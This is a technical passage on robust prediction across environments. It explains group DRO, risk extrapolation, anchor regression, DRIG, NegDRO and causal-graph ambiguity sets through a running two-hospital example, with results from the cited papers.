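Data from several environments can define an ambiguity set directly, without a ball or a transport cost. We can mix the environments, which covers any future hospital whose data look like a blend of the data already seen. We can also extrapolate, by measuring how the environments differ and including distributions that differ by more in the same direction. With two hospitals in the running example, mixing always leaves some weight on the laboratory reading, while extrapolation can bring the predictor as close to the causal one as we like. But extrapolation enlarges every difference between the hospitals, including those unrelated to the machine, which can push the predictor away from the causal one.

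### Mixing protects only up to the worst environment

Let $R_e(f)$ be the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, for $K$ environments. Group DRO takes every mixture of the $K$ distributions as its ambiguity set. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks in the environments, and a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest number, so

$$\max_{\lambda_e\ge0,\ \sum_e\lambda_e=1}\ \sum_e\lambda_e R_e(f)=\max_e R_e(f).$$

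Protecting against every mixture is therefore the same as minimizing the risk in the worst environment. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) minimize the worst-case risk over groups that the user defines from a suspected shortcut, such as one group for each combination of bird type and background. The set of mixtures is far smaller than an f-divergence ball, because a mixture of $K$ environments has only $K-1$ free weights.

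Suppose the training data come from two hospitals, one with no shift and one whose machine adds noise of variance 1 to the reading. The risks are $R_0$ and $R_1=R_0+b_2^2$, so the second hospital is always the worse one and group DRO minimizes $R_1$. The solution is $(2/3,1/3)$, the best predictor for shifts bounded by $M=1$. Mixing the hospitals cannot protect against stronger shifts, because no mixture has a larger average shift than the second hospital. Adding more hospitals with shift strengths between 0 and 1 does not change the solution.

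Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, and the set of distributions and the set of allowed parameters are both convex and compact, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some distribution in the ambiguity set. It is therefore also a solution of an ordinary training problem with weighted groups. Here that distribution is the second hospital's data alone. In general, finding the right weights requires solving the robust problem first, and common rules such as weighting each group by the inverse of its size may not produce them. Without convexity, there may be no such weights. They give an example with two data points where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every weighting gives a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.

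Their training algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and takes gradient steps on the weighted loss. It takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. For networks that can fit every training point, it helps little without strong regularization or early stopping.

The environment with the highest risk may also just be the noisiest. Suppose staff at the first hospital score severity carelessly, adding an error of variance 1 to the recorded target without affecting either feature. The first hospital's risk is now $R_0+1$, which exceeds $R_0+b_2^2$ for any $b_2$ between −1 and 1. Group DRO then minimizes $R_0+1$ and returns the least-squares solution, $(1/2,1/2)$, which gives no protection against the new machine.

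*Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by allowing regret in place of risk. A predictor's regret in an environment is its risk minus the smallest risk any predictor of the same class achieves there, so the scoring error cancels. Minimizing the largest regret gives $b_2\approx0.41$ whether or not the staff are careless. This is less cautious than the 1/3 from group DRO with careful scoring, because the predictor now also has to stay close to the best one for the first hospital.

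They prove that the largest regret over all mixtures is again the largest regret in any single environment. A single predictor fitted to a mixture cannot do better than separate predictors fitted to each part, so the regret on a mixture is at most the average of the regrets on its parts. If the features have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee extends to environments whose regression function is a weighted average of the training ones. For the squared error, the noise variance must also be constant. *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for principal component analysis, which covers every environment whose covariance matrix is a mixture of the training ones.

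Most earlier work on group DRO used linear models or neural networks. Freni and colleagues adapt it to random forests, which average many regression trees. An ordinary tree divides the feature space into regions and predicts the average target in each one. Their main method keeps these regions but recomputes the tree's predicted values to minimize the largest risk across environments, which is a convex problem. It chooses all the values together because changing one can change which environment has the largest risk. For fixed regions, the values converge to the best possible ones as the data grow. In 100 runs of a simulation with three environments, the average integrated squared error was 2.25 for this forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for a neural network trained with group DRO. A better optimizer can therefore reduce error substantially without enlarging the ambiguity set.

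### Extrapolating with negative weights

Risk extrapolation (REx), introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), still requires the weights to sum to 1 but lets each of them fall as low as $-k$. The worst-case risk becomes

$$\max_{\lambda_e\ge-k,\ \sum_e\lambda_e=1}\ \sum_e\lambda_eR_e(f)=(1+Kk)\max_eR_e(f)-k\sum_eR_e(f).$$

The worst choice of weights is $-k$ for every environment except the one with the highest risk, which gets the remaining $1+(K-1)k$. Setting $k=0$ gives group DRO. As $k$ grows, the objective penalizes differences between the risks more heavily, and in the limit the predictor must have the same risk in every environment.

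With the two original hospitals (and careful scoring), the weights are $-k$ and $1+k$, so the objective is

$$(1+k)R_1-kR_0=R_0+(1+k)b_2^2.$$

This is the worst-case risk for shifts of strength up to $1+k$. The best predictor has $b_2=1/(3+k)$ and $b_1=1-b_2$, and it approaches the causal predictor as $k$ grows. So $k$ sets the size of the shift, as $\alpha$ did for the learned transport costs.

These weights may not correspond to any real distribution, because subtracting $k$ times one density from $1+k$ times another can give negative values. If the machine noise is normal, the combined density becomes negative at readings close to the true severity once $k$ exceeds about 2.4. If the second machine instead adds a constant offset of 1, the density is negative at very low readings for every positive $k$. Neither case matters here, because the squared error of a linear predictor depends only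 on second moments, and the combination has the second moments of a real shift of strength $1+k$. For other losses and models, the extrapolated set can contain distributions that no intervention could produce.

Colored MNIST, a test built from images of handwritten digits, shows both the use of extrapolation and this side effect. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, but random errors in the labels limit a classifier that uses shape to 75% accuracy. The digits are red or green, and color agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% at test time. In every mixture of the training environments, color agrees with the label at least 80% of the time, so optimizing over mixtures favors a classifier that uses color. With weights of $1+k$ on the first environment and $-k$ on the second, the agreement becomes $80-10k$ percent, which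 reaches the test value at $k=7$. But the same bound also allows weights of −7 on the first and 8 on the second, for which color would have to agree with the label 160% of the time.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Minimax REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| REx with a variance penalty | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8% | 66.9% |
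| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ignoring color lowered REx's training accuracy to about 16 points below group DRO's. However, the high test accuracies relied on settings tuned on the test set. In a benchmark suite's version of the task, the researchers chose settings using held-out training data, and REx reached 52.1% compared with 52.0% for ordinary training. The two were also close on three sets of real images. Held-out training data favor settings that make the model rely on color, because color predicts well in those data. Extrapolation defines a set that includes the test distribution, but choosing $k$ in the usual way, with held-out training data, can undo the benefit.

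The version with a variance penalty adds $\beta$ times the variance of the risks to their sum. The researchers found it simpler and more stable than the minimax version, but $\beta$ is harder to interpret than $k$ because only $k$ translates directly into a shift strength. In the running example, the variance is $b_2^4/4$, which is almost flat near zero, so getting $b_2$ down to 0.1 takes $\beta=3{,}000$, compared with $k=7$ in the minimax version.

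Equal risks can also identify causal coefficients. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves this for linear models with normal noise when the environments include three interventions on each feature, each fixing it at a different value. If a predictor had a wrong coefficient, its risk under one of these interventions would equal its risk without the intervention only if the fixed value solved a quadratic equation. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so at least one of the three values would make the risks unequal and rule the predictor out.

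### Anchor regression and DRIG

Anchor regression enlarges shifts instead of extrapolating risks. An anchor $A$ is a variable that nothing else in the model influences, such as the label of the environment. Let $e_b=Y-b^\top X$ be the prediction error and $P_Ae_b$ its best linear prediction from the anchor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e_b-P_Ae_b)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_Ae_b)^2\big].$$

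If the anchor is the environment label and the variables are centered, $P_Ae_b$ is the average error in each environment. At $\gamma=1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the solution is least squares on the pooled data. A larger $\gamma$ penalizes predictors whose average error varies between environments. The method takes little computation because it is least squares on transformed data.

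The worst-case theorem assumes a linear structural causal model in which the anchor adds a shift $DA$ to the equations, for some unknown matrix $D$. The anchor may act on the features, the target or hidden variables. The objective above then equals the worst-case risk over all shifts $v$ with

$$vv^\top\preceq\gamma\,D\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,D^\top,$$

where $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. In every direction, the squared shift is at most $\gamma$ times the mean squared shift seen in training. If the anchor never moved the variables in some direction, the right side is zero there and the set contains no shift in that direction, however large $\gamma$ is.

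If an anchor that is 1 or −1 with equal probability shifts $X$ in the earlier model with a hidden common cause $H$, the anchor regression slope is $(4+\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$. As $\gamma$ grows, the slope falls from 5/3, the pooled least squares value, toward the causal effect of 1. Under a shift of 1.8 in $X$, the risk is 4.66 for least squares, 5 for the causal predictor and 4.28 for anchor regression with $\gamma=5$. If the anchor shifts $H$ instead, the anchor regression slope is $(4+3\gamma)/(2+\gamma)$, which tends to 3, the optimum found earlier for unlimited shifts in $H$. Anchor regression adjusts to the shifts in the data, so the user doesn't have to know which variable the anchor moves.

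But anchor regression detects only shifts in averages. When the second machine in the running example adds noise with mean zero, the average error of every predictor is zero in both hospitals. The penalty is therefore zero, and anchor regression returns the pooled least squares solution, $(0.6,0.4)$, for every positive $\gamma$.

Shen and colleagues remove this restriction with a method called distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG). It needs a reference environment, labeled 0, where the noise is weakest in every direction. With weights $\omega_e$ that sum to 1, DRIG minimizes

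$$R_0(b)+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e\big(R_e(b)-R_0(b)\big).$$

Let $S_e$ be the second-moment matrix of all the noises in environment $e$, including any shifts. The main theorem states that the DRIG solution minimizes the worst-case risk over all test noises $v$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\preceq S_0+\gamma\sum_e\omega_e(S_e-S_0).$$

As in the earlier identity for linear models, the risk never decreases as $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ grows, so the worst case is at the bound. Substituting the bound into the risk gives the DRIG objective.

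With equal weights on the two hospitals, the objective is $R_0+(\gamma/2)b_2^2$, so DRIG protects against machine shifts up to strength $\gamma/2$. DRIG's set also excludes the disease-dependent shifts that made the Wasserstein ball around the reading too cautious, because if the machine's shift were correlated with $N_Y$ while $N_Y$ kept its variance, the second moments would violate the matrix inequality.

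When environments differ only in their means, DRIG and anchor regression coincide if one measures the shifts from the reference environment. In general, for $\gamma\ge1$, the set of shifts for least squares on the reference environment lies inside the set for pooled least squares, which lies inside the anchor regression set, which lies inside the DRIG set. With two environments, anchor regression protects in at most two directions, however many variables shifted, while DRIG can protect in every direction if every variable received extra noise. Group DRO has no parameter for enlarging its set, so if one environment has the strongest noise in every direction, the protection extends no further than that environment.

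The table compares the methods when the second machine adds noise of variance 1 with mean zero.

| Method | Protects up to strength | $b_2$ | Risk at $m=0$ | Risk at $m=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, first hospital | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Pooled least squares | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.16 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
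| DRIG, $\gamma=5$ | 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Minimax REx, $k=4$ | 5 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Causal predictor | No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

DRIG and minimax REx give the same predictor here when $\gamma=2(1+k)$. They differ with more environments, because DRIG's weights are fixed in advance, while minimax REx's weights depend on which environment is worst for the current predictor.

As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, DRIG picks the predictor with the lowest reference risk among those for which the weighted average gradient of the risk across environments equals the gradient in the reference environment. Shen and colleagues show that this is the causal predictor if the interventions vary every feature and do not act directly on the target or the hidden variables.

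### Negative weights without convexity

DRIG puts a negative weight on the reference risk when $\gamma$ is large, but its objective remains convex because the other environments vary at least as much as the reference in every direction. Minimax REx lacks this guarantee, so its objective can be nonconvex. In *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) study when ordinary gradient methods can still solve the same minimax problem for linear regression, which they call negative weight DRO (NegDRO).

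Suppose there are three hospitals. The first has no shift, the second has exposures with extra variance 1, and the third has the noisy machine. With $s=1-b_1-b_2$, their risks are

$$R_0=s^2+(1-b_2)^2+b_2^2,\qquad R_0+s^2,\qquad R_0+b_2^2.$$

If the second hospital has weight −2, the coefficient of $s^2$ in the weighted sum is $1-2=-1$, so the sum curves downward in $b_1$. Taking the maximum over the weights keeps the objective from falling without limit, but doesn't restore convexity. At $k=6$, the objective has two minima, at $(0.8,0.1)$ and $(1,0.1)$, both with value 0.90. Halfway between them, at $(0.9,0.1)$, the objective is 0.95, which is impossible for a convex function.

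Either minimum is acceptable, because both have $b_2=1/(4+k)$ and both approach the causal predictor as $k$ grows. Wang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. Suppose that the environments differ by additive shifts in the features, that the target receives no shift, and that some weighted average of the shifts in one group of environments exceeds a weighted average in another group in every direction. Then, apart from sampling error, every $b$ satisfies

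$$\lVert b-\beta\rVert\le\frac{C}{h}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{1+kK}+g(b)\Big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the vector of causal coefficients, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance of the target, $h$ a measure of how much the environments differ, $C$ a constant, and $g(b)$ the size of the gradient of the rescaled objective (or of its smallest subgradient where there is a kink). If gradient descent stops at a point where $g(b)$ is close to zero and $k$ is large, that point must be close to $\beta$. This result holds even if the features and the target have hidden common causes.

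Each environment's risk is a quadratic function of $b-\beta$, and only the quadratic part differs between environments. The negative weights nearly cancel the constant and linear parts, which all the environments share. The remainder grows with the distance from $\beta$, so the gradient cannot vanish far from $\beta$.

Searching for an invariant set of features means checking up to $2^p$ subsets of $p$ features, and in the researchers' simulations, methods that do this took over half an hour at $p=25$. NegDRO avoids the search, but its sampling error shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The simulations showed the same rate. It is still unknown whether an efficient algorithm can reach the usual $n^{-1/2}$.

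The condition on the groups requires more than having every feature vary. If the hospital with no shift is removed, both features still vary between the remaining two. A predictor has equal risk in both hospitals whenever $s^2=b_2^2$, which holds for the causal predictor but also for $(0.5,0.25)$ and $(1,0.25)$. These other two predictors have a risk of 0.75 in both hospitals, compared with 1 for the causal predictor, so NegDRO moves toward them as $k$ grows. The removed hospital provided a baseline with less variation in both directions.

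The original pair of hospitals violates the condition because exposure never shifts between them, but NegDRO still finds the causal predictor in the limit. Each predictor with $b_2=0$ has the same risk in both hospitals, and $(1,0)$ has the lowest risk of these predictors. Wang and colleagues show that minimizing risk among the equal-risk predictors can make up for limited interventions if there are no hidden common causes and the shifts in direct effects of the target are uncorrelated with the other shifts.

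### Extending DRIG to nonlinear data

In practice, few features follow linear equations, and pixels are especially unlikely to. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, assume that an unknown function $\phi$ maps the features to a smaller set of variables which, together with $Y$, follow a linear structural causal model. The environments shift these variables and possibly $Y$, while $\phi$ and the equations stay the same.

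Their method first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses the features and then reconstructs their distribution. An added loss term pushes the compressed variables toward a normal distribution in each environment. Under suitable conditions, this makes them an affine transformation of $\phi(X)$ (an invertible linear map plus a constant). The method then centers the variables on the reference environment and applies DRIG to them. The linear map is unknown, but a linear predictor can undo it through its coefficients. The researchers prove that the resulting predictor minimizes the worst-case risk over the DRIG set for the true hidden variables, and describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for bounded shifts in a nonlinear model.

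This guarantee holds only if the affine relation holds wherever the test data fall. A large $\gamma$ allows shifts that move the hidden variables well outside their usual range, where the autoencoder had little training data. A linear model can extrapolate there because its equations are the same everywhere, but a trained network may not.

### Differences that point the wrong way

Careless scoring, which made group DRO ignore the new machine, does more harm under extrapolation. With risks of $R_0+1$ and $R_0+b_2^2$ in the two hospitals, minimax REx gives $b_2=1/(2-k)$ for $k<1$. Increasing $k$ raises the weight on the reading until $k=1$, and from there the solution is $(0,1)$, which ignores exposure and repeats the reading. The method requires equal risks, and the second hospital's risk can match the risk from careless scoring at the first only if the predictor depends fully on the bad machine.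 *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports that REx performs poorly in simulated tasks where the noise in $Y$ varies between environments, and that invariant risk minimization performs better.

In DRIG, the scoring error cancels if the user names the first hospital as the reference, because a constant difference in risk does not change the minimizer. But the general formula of Shen and colleagues uses the environment with the smallest risk as the reference. Here that is the hospital with the new machine, so DRIG would extrapolate from the new machine toward the old one. The theorem does not protect against this mistake, because the scoring error breaks the assumption that one environment has the weakest noise in every direction.

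Shifts in the target itself also change the limit. Suppose the second hospital has extra machine noise of variance $m_1$ and also extra variation in the disease of variance $q_1$. Its risk exceeds the first hospital's by $m_1b_2^2+q_1(1-b_2)^2$, which is never zero, so no predictor has the same risk in both hospitals. As the extrapolation grows, DRIG and minimax REx tend to

$$b_2=\frac{q_1}{m_1+q_1}.$$

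With $m_1=q_1$, both methods return $(1/2,1/2)$ at every strength. This is the right answer if the machine and the disease keep changing in equal measure, and the DRIG theorem still holds. But if only the machine changes at the next hospital, with strength 10, this predictor has risk 3, while the causal predictor has risk 1. Data from the two training hospitals can't be used to separate the two changes, because both happened at once.

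The failure that is hardest to notice occurs when a mechanism doesn't vary across the training environments. Suppose the example also includes a second laboratory reading, $X_3\leftarrow Y+N_3$, from a machine that is identical in both hospitals. Least squares at the first hospital gives each of the three features a weight of 1/3. As the shift in $X_2$ is extrapolated further, the predictor tends to $(1/2,0,1/2)$. Part of the weight removed from $X_2$ moves to $X_3$, which is also an effect of the disease and equally exposed to a new machine. A shift of strength $m$ in $X_3$ adds $m/9$ to the risk of least squares but $m/4$ to the risk of the limiting predictor. Increasing $\gamma$ or $k$ cannot help, because both multiply a difference that is zero for $X_3$.

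## Specifying which mechanisms in a causal graph may change

Extrapolation failed in the last example because the second laboratory machine was identical at both training hospitals. Someone who knows that hospitals replace their machines can include that change in the ambiguity set without having observed it. This requires a causal graph and a list of the mechanisms that may differ at test time.

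### One factor for each mechanism

If the noises in a structural causal model are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_d)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid\text{direct causes of }v_i).$$

Each factor describes one mechanism, so an intervention on a variable replaces that variable's factor and leaves the others alone. A factorized ambiguity set fixes some factors at their training values and lets the rest vary. For the running example with the second reading, $X_3\leftarrow Y+N_3$, the product is

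$$P(X_1)\,P(Y\mid X_1)\,P(X_2\mid Y)\,P(X_3\mid Y).$$

The table gives the linear predictor with the smallest worst-case risk when some of these factors may change without limit.

| Factors that may change | Best predictor $(b_1,b_2,b_3)$ | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 |
| $P(X_1)$ | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.33 |
| $P(X_2\mid Y)$ | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | 0.50 |
| $P(X_2\mid Y)$ and $P(X_3\mid Y)$ | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 |
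| $P(Y\mid X_1)$ | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | 0.50 |
| $P(Y\mid X_1)$ and $P(X_2\mid Y)$ | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 |

The causal predictor is best in only one row, where both machines may change and the disease may not. It is also best when every factor except the target's may change, the case the minimax theorem covers. In the last two rows exposure gets no weight, although it is the only direct cause of $Y$. If both machines may shift with strength at most $M$, each reading gets a weight of $1/(3+M)$ and exposure gets the rest.

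A selection diagram records such choices by adding nodes, usually labeled $S$, to the causal graph, with an arrow from an $S$ node to each variable whose mechanism may differ between a source of training data and the target environment. As defined in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025), an arrow from $S$ means that the mechanism may differ, but need not. Omitting the arrow is a stronger assumption, since it requires the same equation and the same noise distribution in both places. A double-headed arrow between two variables stands for a hidden common cause. Such variables share noise, so they need a joint factor instead of two separate ones.

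Probability theory lets us factor a distribution in any order, but only the causal order gives one mechanism per factor. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) give an example in which doctors decide whether to order a laboratory test, $T$, based on a patient's age $A$ and disease $Y$. If we factor the joint distribution using $P(T\mid Y)$ and $P(A\mid T,Y)$, changing only $P(T\mid Y)$ can also change the distribution of ages. Suppose that, among patients with the same disease status, half are old, and doctors test 80% of the old patients and 20% of the young ones. Old patients then make up 80% of those tested. If the next hospital tests everyone and $P(A\mid T,Y)$ stays fixed, 80% of its patients will be old, although no testing policy can change anyone's age. Changing the causal factor $P(T\mid A,Y)$ instead leaves the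 distribution of ages unchanged.

### Reweighting a single mechanism

The f-divergence ball did not capture causal structure because its adversary could reweight every mechanism at once. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) restricts the reweighting to one factor, and uses it to evaluate a finished model rather than to train one.

The user names a variable $T$ whose mechanism may change, the variables $U$ on which it may depend, and a fraction $\alpha$. The procedure first estimates $\mu(T,U)$, the expected loss given $T$ and $U$. Then, for each value of $U$, it finds the threshold $\eta(U)$ that $\mu$ exceeds with probability $\alpha$. Finally, it averages the loss over the cases above the threshold, which gives

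$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\eta(U)+\tfrac1\alpha\big(\mu(T,U)-\eta(U)\big)_+\Big].$$

Since the procedure keeps the same fraction at every value of $U$, the distribution of $U$ does not change. The distribution of the remaining variables given $T$ and $U$ also stays the same. Only $P(T\mid U)$ changes, and no value of $T$ can receive more than $1/\alpha$ times its training weight, which is the CVaR ball applied to a single conditional distribution.

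In the running example with two features and normal noise, we can compare the ordinary CVaR ball with one that reweights only the conditional distribution of the reading $X_2$ given $X_1$ and $Y$.

| Fraction $\alpha$ | Everything reweighted: least squares | Everything reweighted: causal | Only $X_2$ reweighted: least squares | Only $X_2$ reweighted: causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
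| 0.5 | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 4.39 | 1.82 | 1.00 |

The causal predictor again has twice the worst-case risk of least squares over the ordinary ball. When the reweighting can affect only the reading, the causal predictor's risk stays at 1, and the best predictor approaches the causal one as $\alpha$ shrinks.

Plugging flexible machine-learning estimates of $\mu$ and $\eta$ directly into the worst-case formula biases the result, because these estimates converge slowly. Subbaswamy and colleagues split the data into parts, estimate both functions on data outside the part they evaluate, and add a correction term that cancels the leading effect of the errors. The estimate converges at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate and comes with confidence intervals, as long as the errors in $\mu$ and $\eta$ shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$. Its variance grows like $1/\alpha^2$, so small subpopulations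 need a lot of data.

The method was tested on a model that diagnoses sepsis, using records of 278,947 emergency visits at one hospital. The mechanism allowed to change was the decision to order a laboratory test, given demographics and disease status. This hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, whereas a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. In the worst-case subpopulations at the first hospital, the rate reached 23% at $\alpha=0.39$. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was about equal to the estimated worst case for that $\alpha$. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only one pair of hospitals, and a worst-case estimate should normally be lower than the observed accuracy. The two agreed only because the second hospital's policy was nearly the worst possible for the model's accuracy at that testing rate.

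In the worst-case subpopulations, the correlation between having sepsis and getting the test fell as $\alpha$ fell, so the model should do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively.

The reweighting is an intervention on $T$ only if $U$ is suitable. If there are no hidden common causes, $U$ is suitable when it includes every variable that is not an effect of $T$. But the adversary's new policy may depend on anything in $U$, so including more variables makes the set larger, just as the Wasserstein ball was larger when its shifts could depend on the patients' files. Like any reweighting, the method cannot cover events that never occur in the data.

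### Changing a mechanism through a few parameters

Thams and colleagues object that it is hard to choose a plausible $\alpha$. In their small simulation, half of the patients are sick, and doctors test 73% of the sick and 27% of the healthy. At any $\alpha$ below 0.27, the worst-case subpopulation has every healthy patient tested and no sick patient tested, a policy no hospital would adopt. Such a subpopulation exists because 27% of healthy patients were tested and 27% of sick patients were not, which is enough to fill it with only these two groups.

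They instead change the mechanism through a few parameters. For a test that doctors either order or don't, the new log-odds are

$$\log\frac{P_\delta(T=1\mid A,Y)}{P_\delta(T=0\mid A,Y)}=\log\frac{P_0(T=1\mid A,Y)}{P_0(T=0\mid A,Y)}+\delta_0+\delta_1Y.$$

$\delta_0$ raises or lowers the log-odds of testing for everyone, and $\delta_1$ adds a further change for the sick. The change has a simple form, but the original log-odds can be any function of age and disease. The same construction works for normal distributions and other exponential families, and for several mechanisms at once.

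The next step is to find the $\delta$ that hurts the model most within some bound $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\lambda$. One could reweight the training data for each candidate $\delta$, but the weights can become enormous and the search is generally not concave. Thams and colleagues approximate the risk near the training distribution instead:

$$R_\delta\approx R_0+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta.$$

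Both $g$ and $H$ are averages over the training data. With a single parameter added to the log-odds of $T$,

$$g=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,T\mid A,Y)],\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}\big(\ell,(T-\mathbb{E}[T\mid A,Y])^2\mid A,Y\big)\big].$$

$g$ is positive if, on average, the loss is higher for tested patients than for untested ones of the same age and disease status. One can estimate $g$ and $H$ by regressing the loss and $T$ on age and disease and combining the residuals. Efficient algorithms exist for maximizing a quadratic function over a ball, even when the function is not concave.

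The approximation is exact for mean shifts in linear models, such as a constant offset in the laboratory reading. In other cases, it is reliable only for small shifts.

An analyst can also use the parameters to show the worst case to someone who knows the hospital, and tighten the set if the policy is absurd. In the simulation, the model's accuracy was 75% before any shift.

| Allowed change | Worst policy in the set | Accuracy |
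|---|---|---|
| Any $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ | All healthy patients tested, no sick ones | 16% |
| Any $\delta_0$, with $\delta_1$ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
| $\delta_1=0$, with testing falling by at most 20 percentage points | Fewer tests for both groups | 69% |

Each restriction on the set of allowed shifts raises the reported accuracy, so a developer who keeps tightening the set until the accuracy looks good learns nothing about how the model will perform at the next hospital. Each restriction must be justified by what hospitals do. Thams and colleagues warn that the result gives false confidence if the specified shifts leave out important real ones.

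A larger experiment used a classifier that predicts gender from computer-generated faces. The mechanisms behind eight attributes, such as baldness and glasses, could change through 31 parameters, with $\lambda=2$. Accuracy was 91.2% before any shift, 87.4% under the shift found with the quadratic approximation, and 88.9% under the shift found by searching over reweighted losses. The quadratic method found the more damaging shift in 96% of runs and took 0.01 seconds instead of 2.14. The reweighting search predicted an accuracy of 82.1% for its own shift, well below the true 88.9%, probably because maximizing a noisy estimate of the loss favors shifts for which the estimate is too high.

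### Every causal model that fits the data

Both methods use one training distribution and assume that the data determine the unchanged factors. When there are hidden common causes and the data come from several sources, even unlimited data may not determine the risk in the target environment. In that case, Jalaldoust and colleagues compute the largest risk among all causal models that reproduce the source data and are consistent with the selection diagram, a problem they call partial transportability.

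For discrete variables, this becomes a finite optimization problem. A yes-or-no variable $Y$ with one yes-or-no cause $X$ can depend on it in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, a copy of $X$ or the reverse of $X$. However complicated the noise is, it only determines which of these four functions applies, so we can replace it with four probabilities. We represent a hidden common cause of two variables as dependence between the functions that apply to them.

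The procedure sets up one such model for each source and one for the target. Each source model must reproduce its source's data. If the diagram rules out a difference in a variable's mechanism between two domains, their models must assign the same probabilities to the variable's possible functions. Maximizing the target risk under these constraints gives a tight upper bound on that risk, meaning that no smaller bound would be valid without further data or assumptions.

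A binary variable with ten binary causes already has $2^{1024}$ possible functions, so larger problems need an approximation. Jalaldoust and colleagues use one neural network per variable, with shared parameters wherever two environments share a mechanism. They raise the target risk by gradient ascent, with a likelihood term that keeps the source models close to their data. If a group of variables linked by hidden common causes has the same mechanisms in the target as in one of the sources, the method estimates that part of the model from that source beforehand and leaves it fixed.

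In one example, Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three classifiers on yes-or-no variables. The target $Y$ is the parity of ten direct causes (whether an odd number of them are 1), except that a hidden variable flips the result 20% of the time. A feature $W$ is a noisy record of whether the flip happened. Another feature, $Z$, copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise. The mechanisms of the ten causes and of $W$ may change, while those of $Y$ and $Z$ stay fixed. In the target environment they consider, $W$ is pure noise. The error rates in the two sources and the target are theirs, and the worst case follows from the equations.

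| Classifier | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of the causes, corrected with $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% | 100% |
| Parity of the causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Copy of $Z$ | 3% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

The classifier that uses $W$ is nearly perfect in both sources but no better than chance in the target. If $W$ were always the opposite of $Y$, this classifier would always be wrong. A classifier that uses only the direct causes is wrong in 20% of cases everywhere. Predicting $Y$ by copying $Z$ is wrong only when $Z$ copies $W$ and $W$ differs from $Y$, which can happen in at most 10% of cases.

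The best predictor depends on which mechanisms can change, not on which features are causes of $Y$. Here the best of the three guarantees belongs to $Z$, an effect of $Y$. The relation between $Z$ and $Y$ is not exactly invariant, since $Z$ sometimes copies the unstable feature, but the mechanism producing $Z$ cannot change. If the diagram also had an arrow from $S$ to $Z$, predicting $Y$ by copying $Z$ could be wrong every time, and the direct causes would have the best guarantee of the three.

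The numerical search put the worst case at about 90% for the classifier that uses $W$ and about 5% for the copy of $Z$, both below the exact values. Gradient ascent can stop before it reaches the maximum, so a computed bound is not guaranteed to hold, even with the tightness theorem.

To train a classifier with the smallest bound, Jalaldoust and colleagues propose Causal Robust Optimization (CRO):

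1. Start with any classifier.
2. Find the compatible causal model in which the classifier has the highest target risk, and sample a dataset from it.
3. Add the dataset to a collection, and retrain the classifier to minimize its largest risk on any dataset in the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new worst case exceeds the largest risk in the collection by less than a chosen tolerance.

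Step 3 is group DRO, but the groups are environments generated from the graph, and these can lie far outside any mixture of the training environments. For discrete variables, the loop ends after finitely many rounds. With enough data and an exact search in step 2, the resulting worst-case risk is within the tolerance of the lowest possible.

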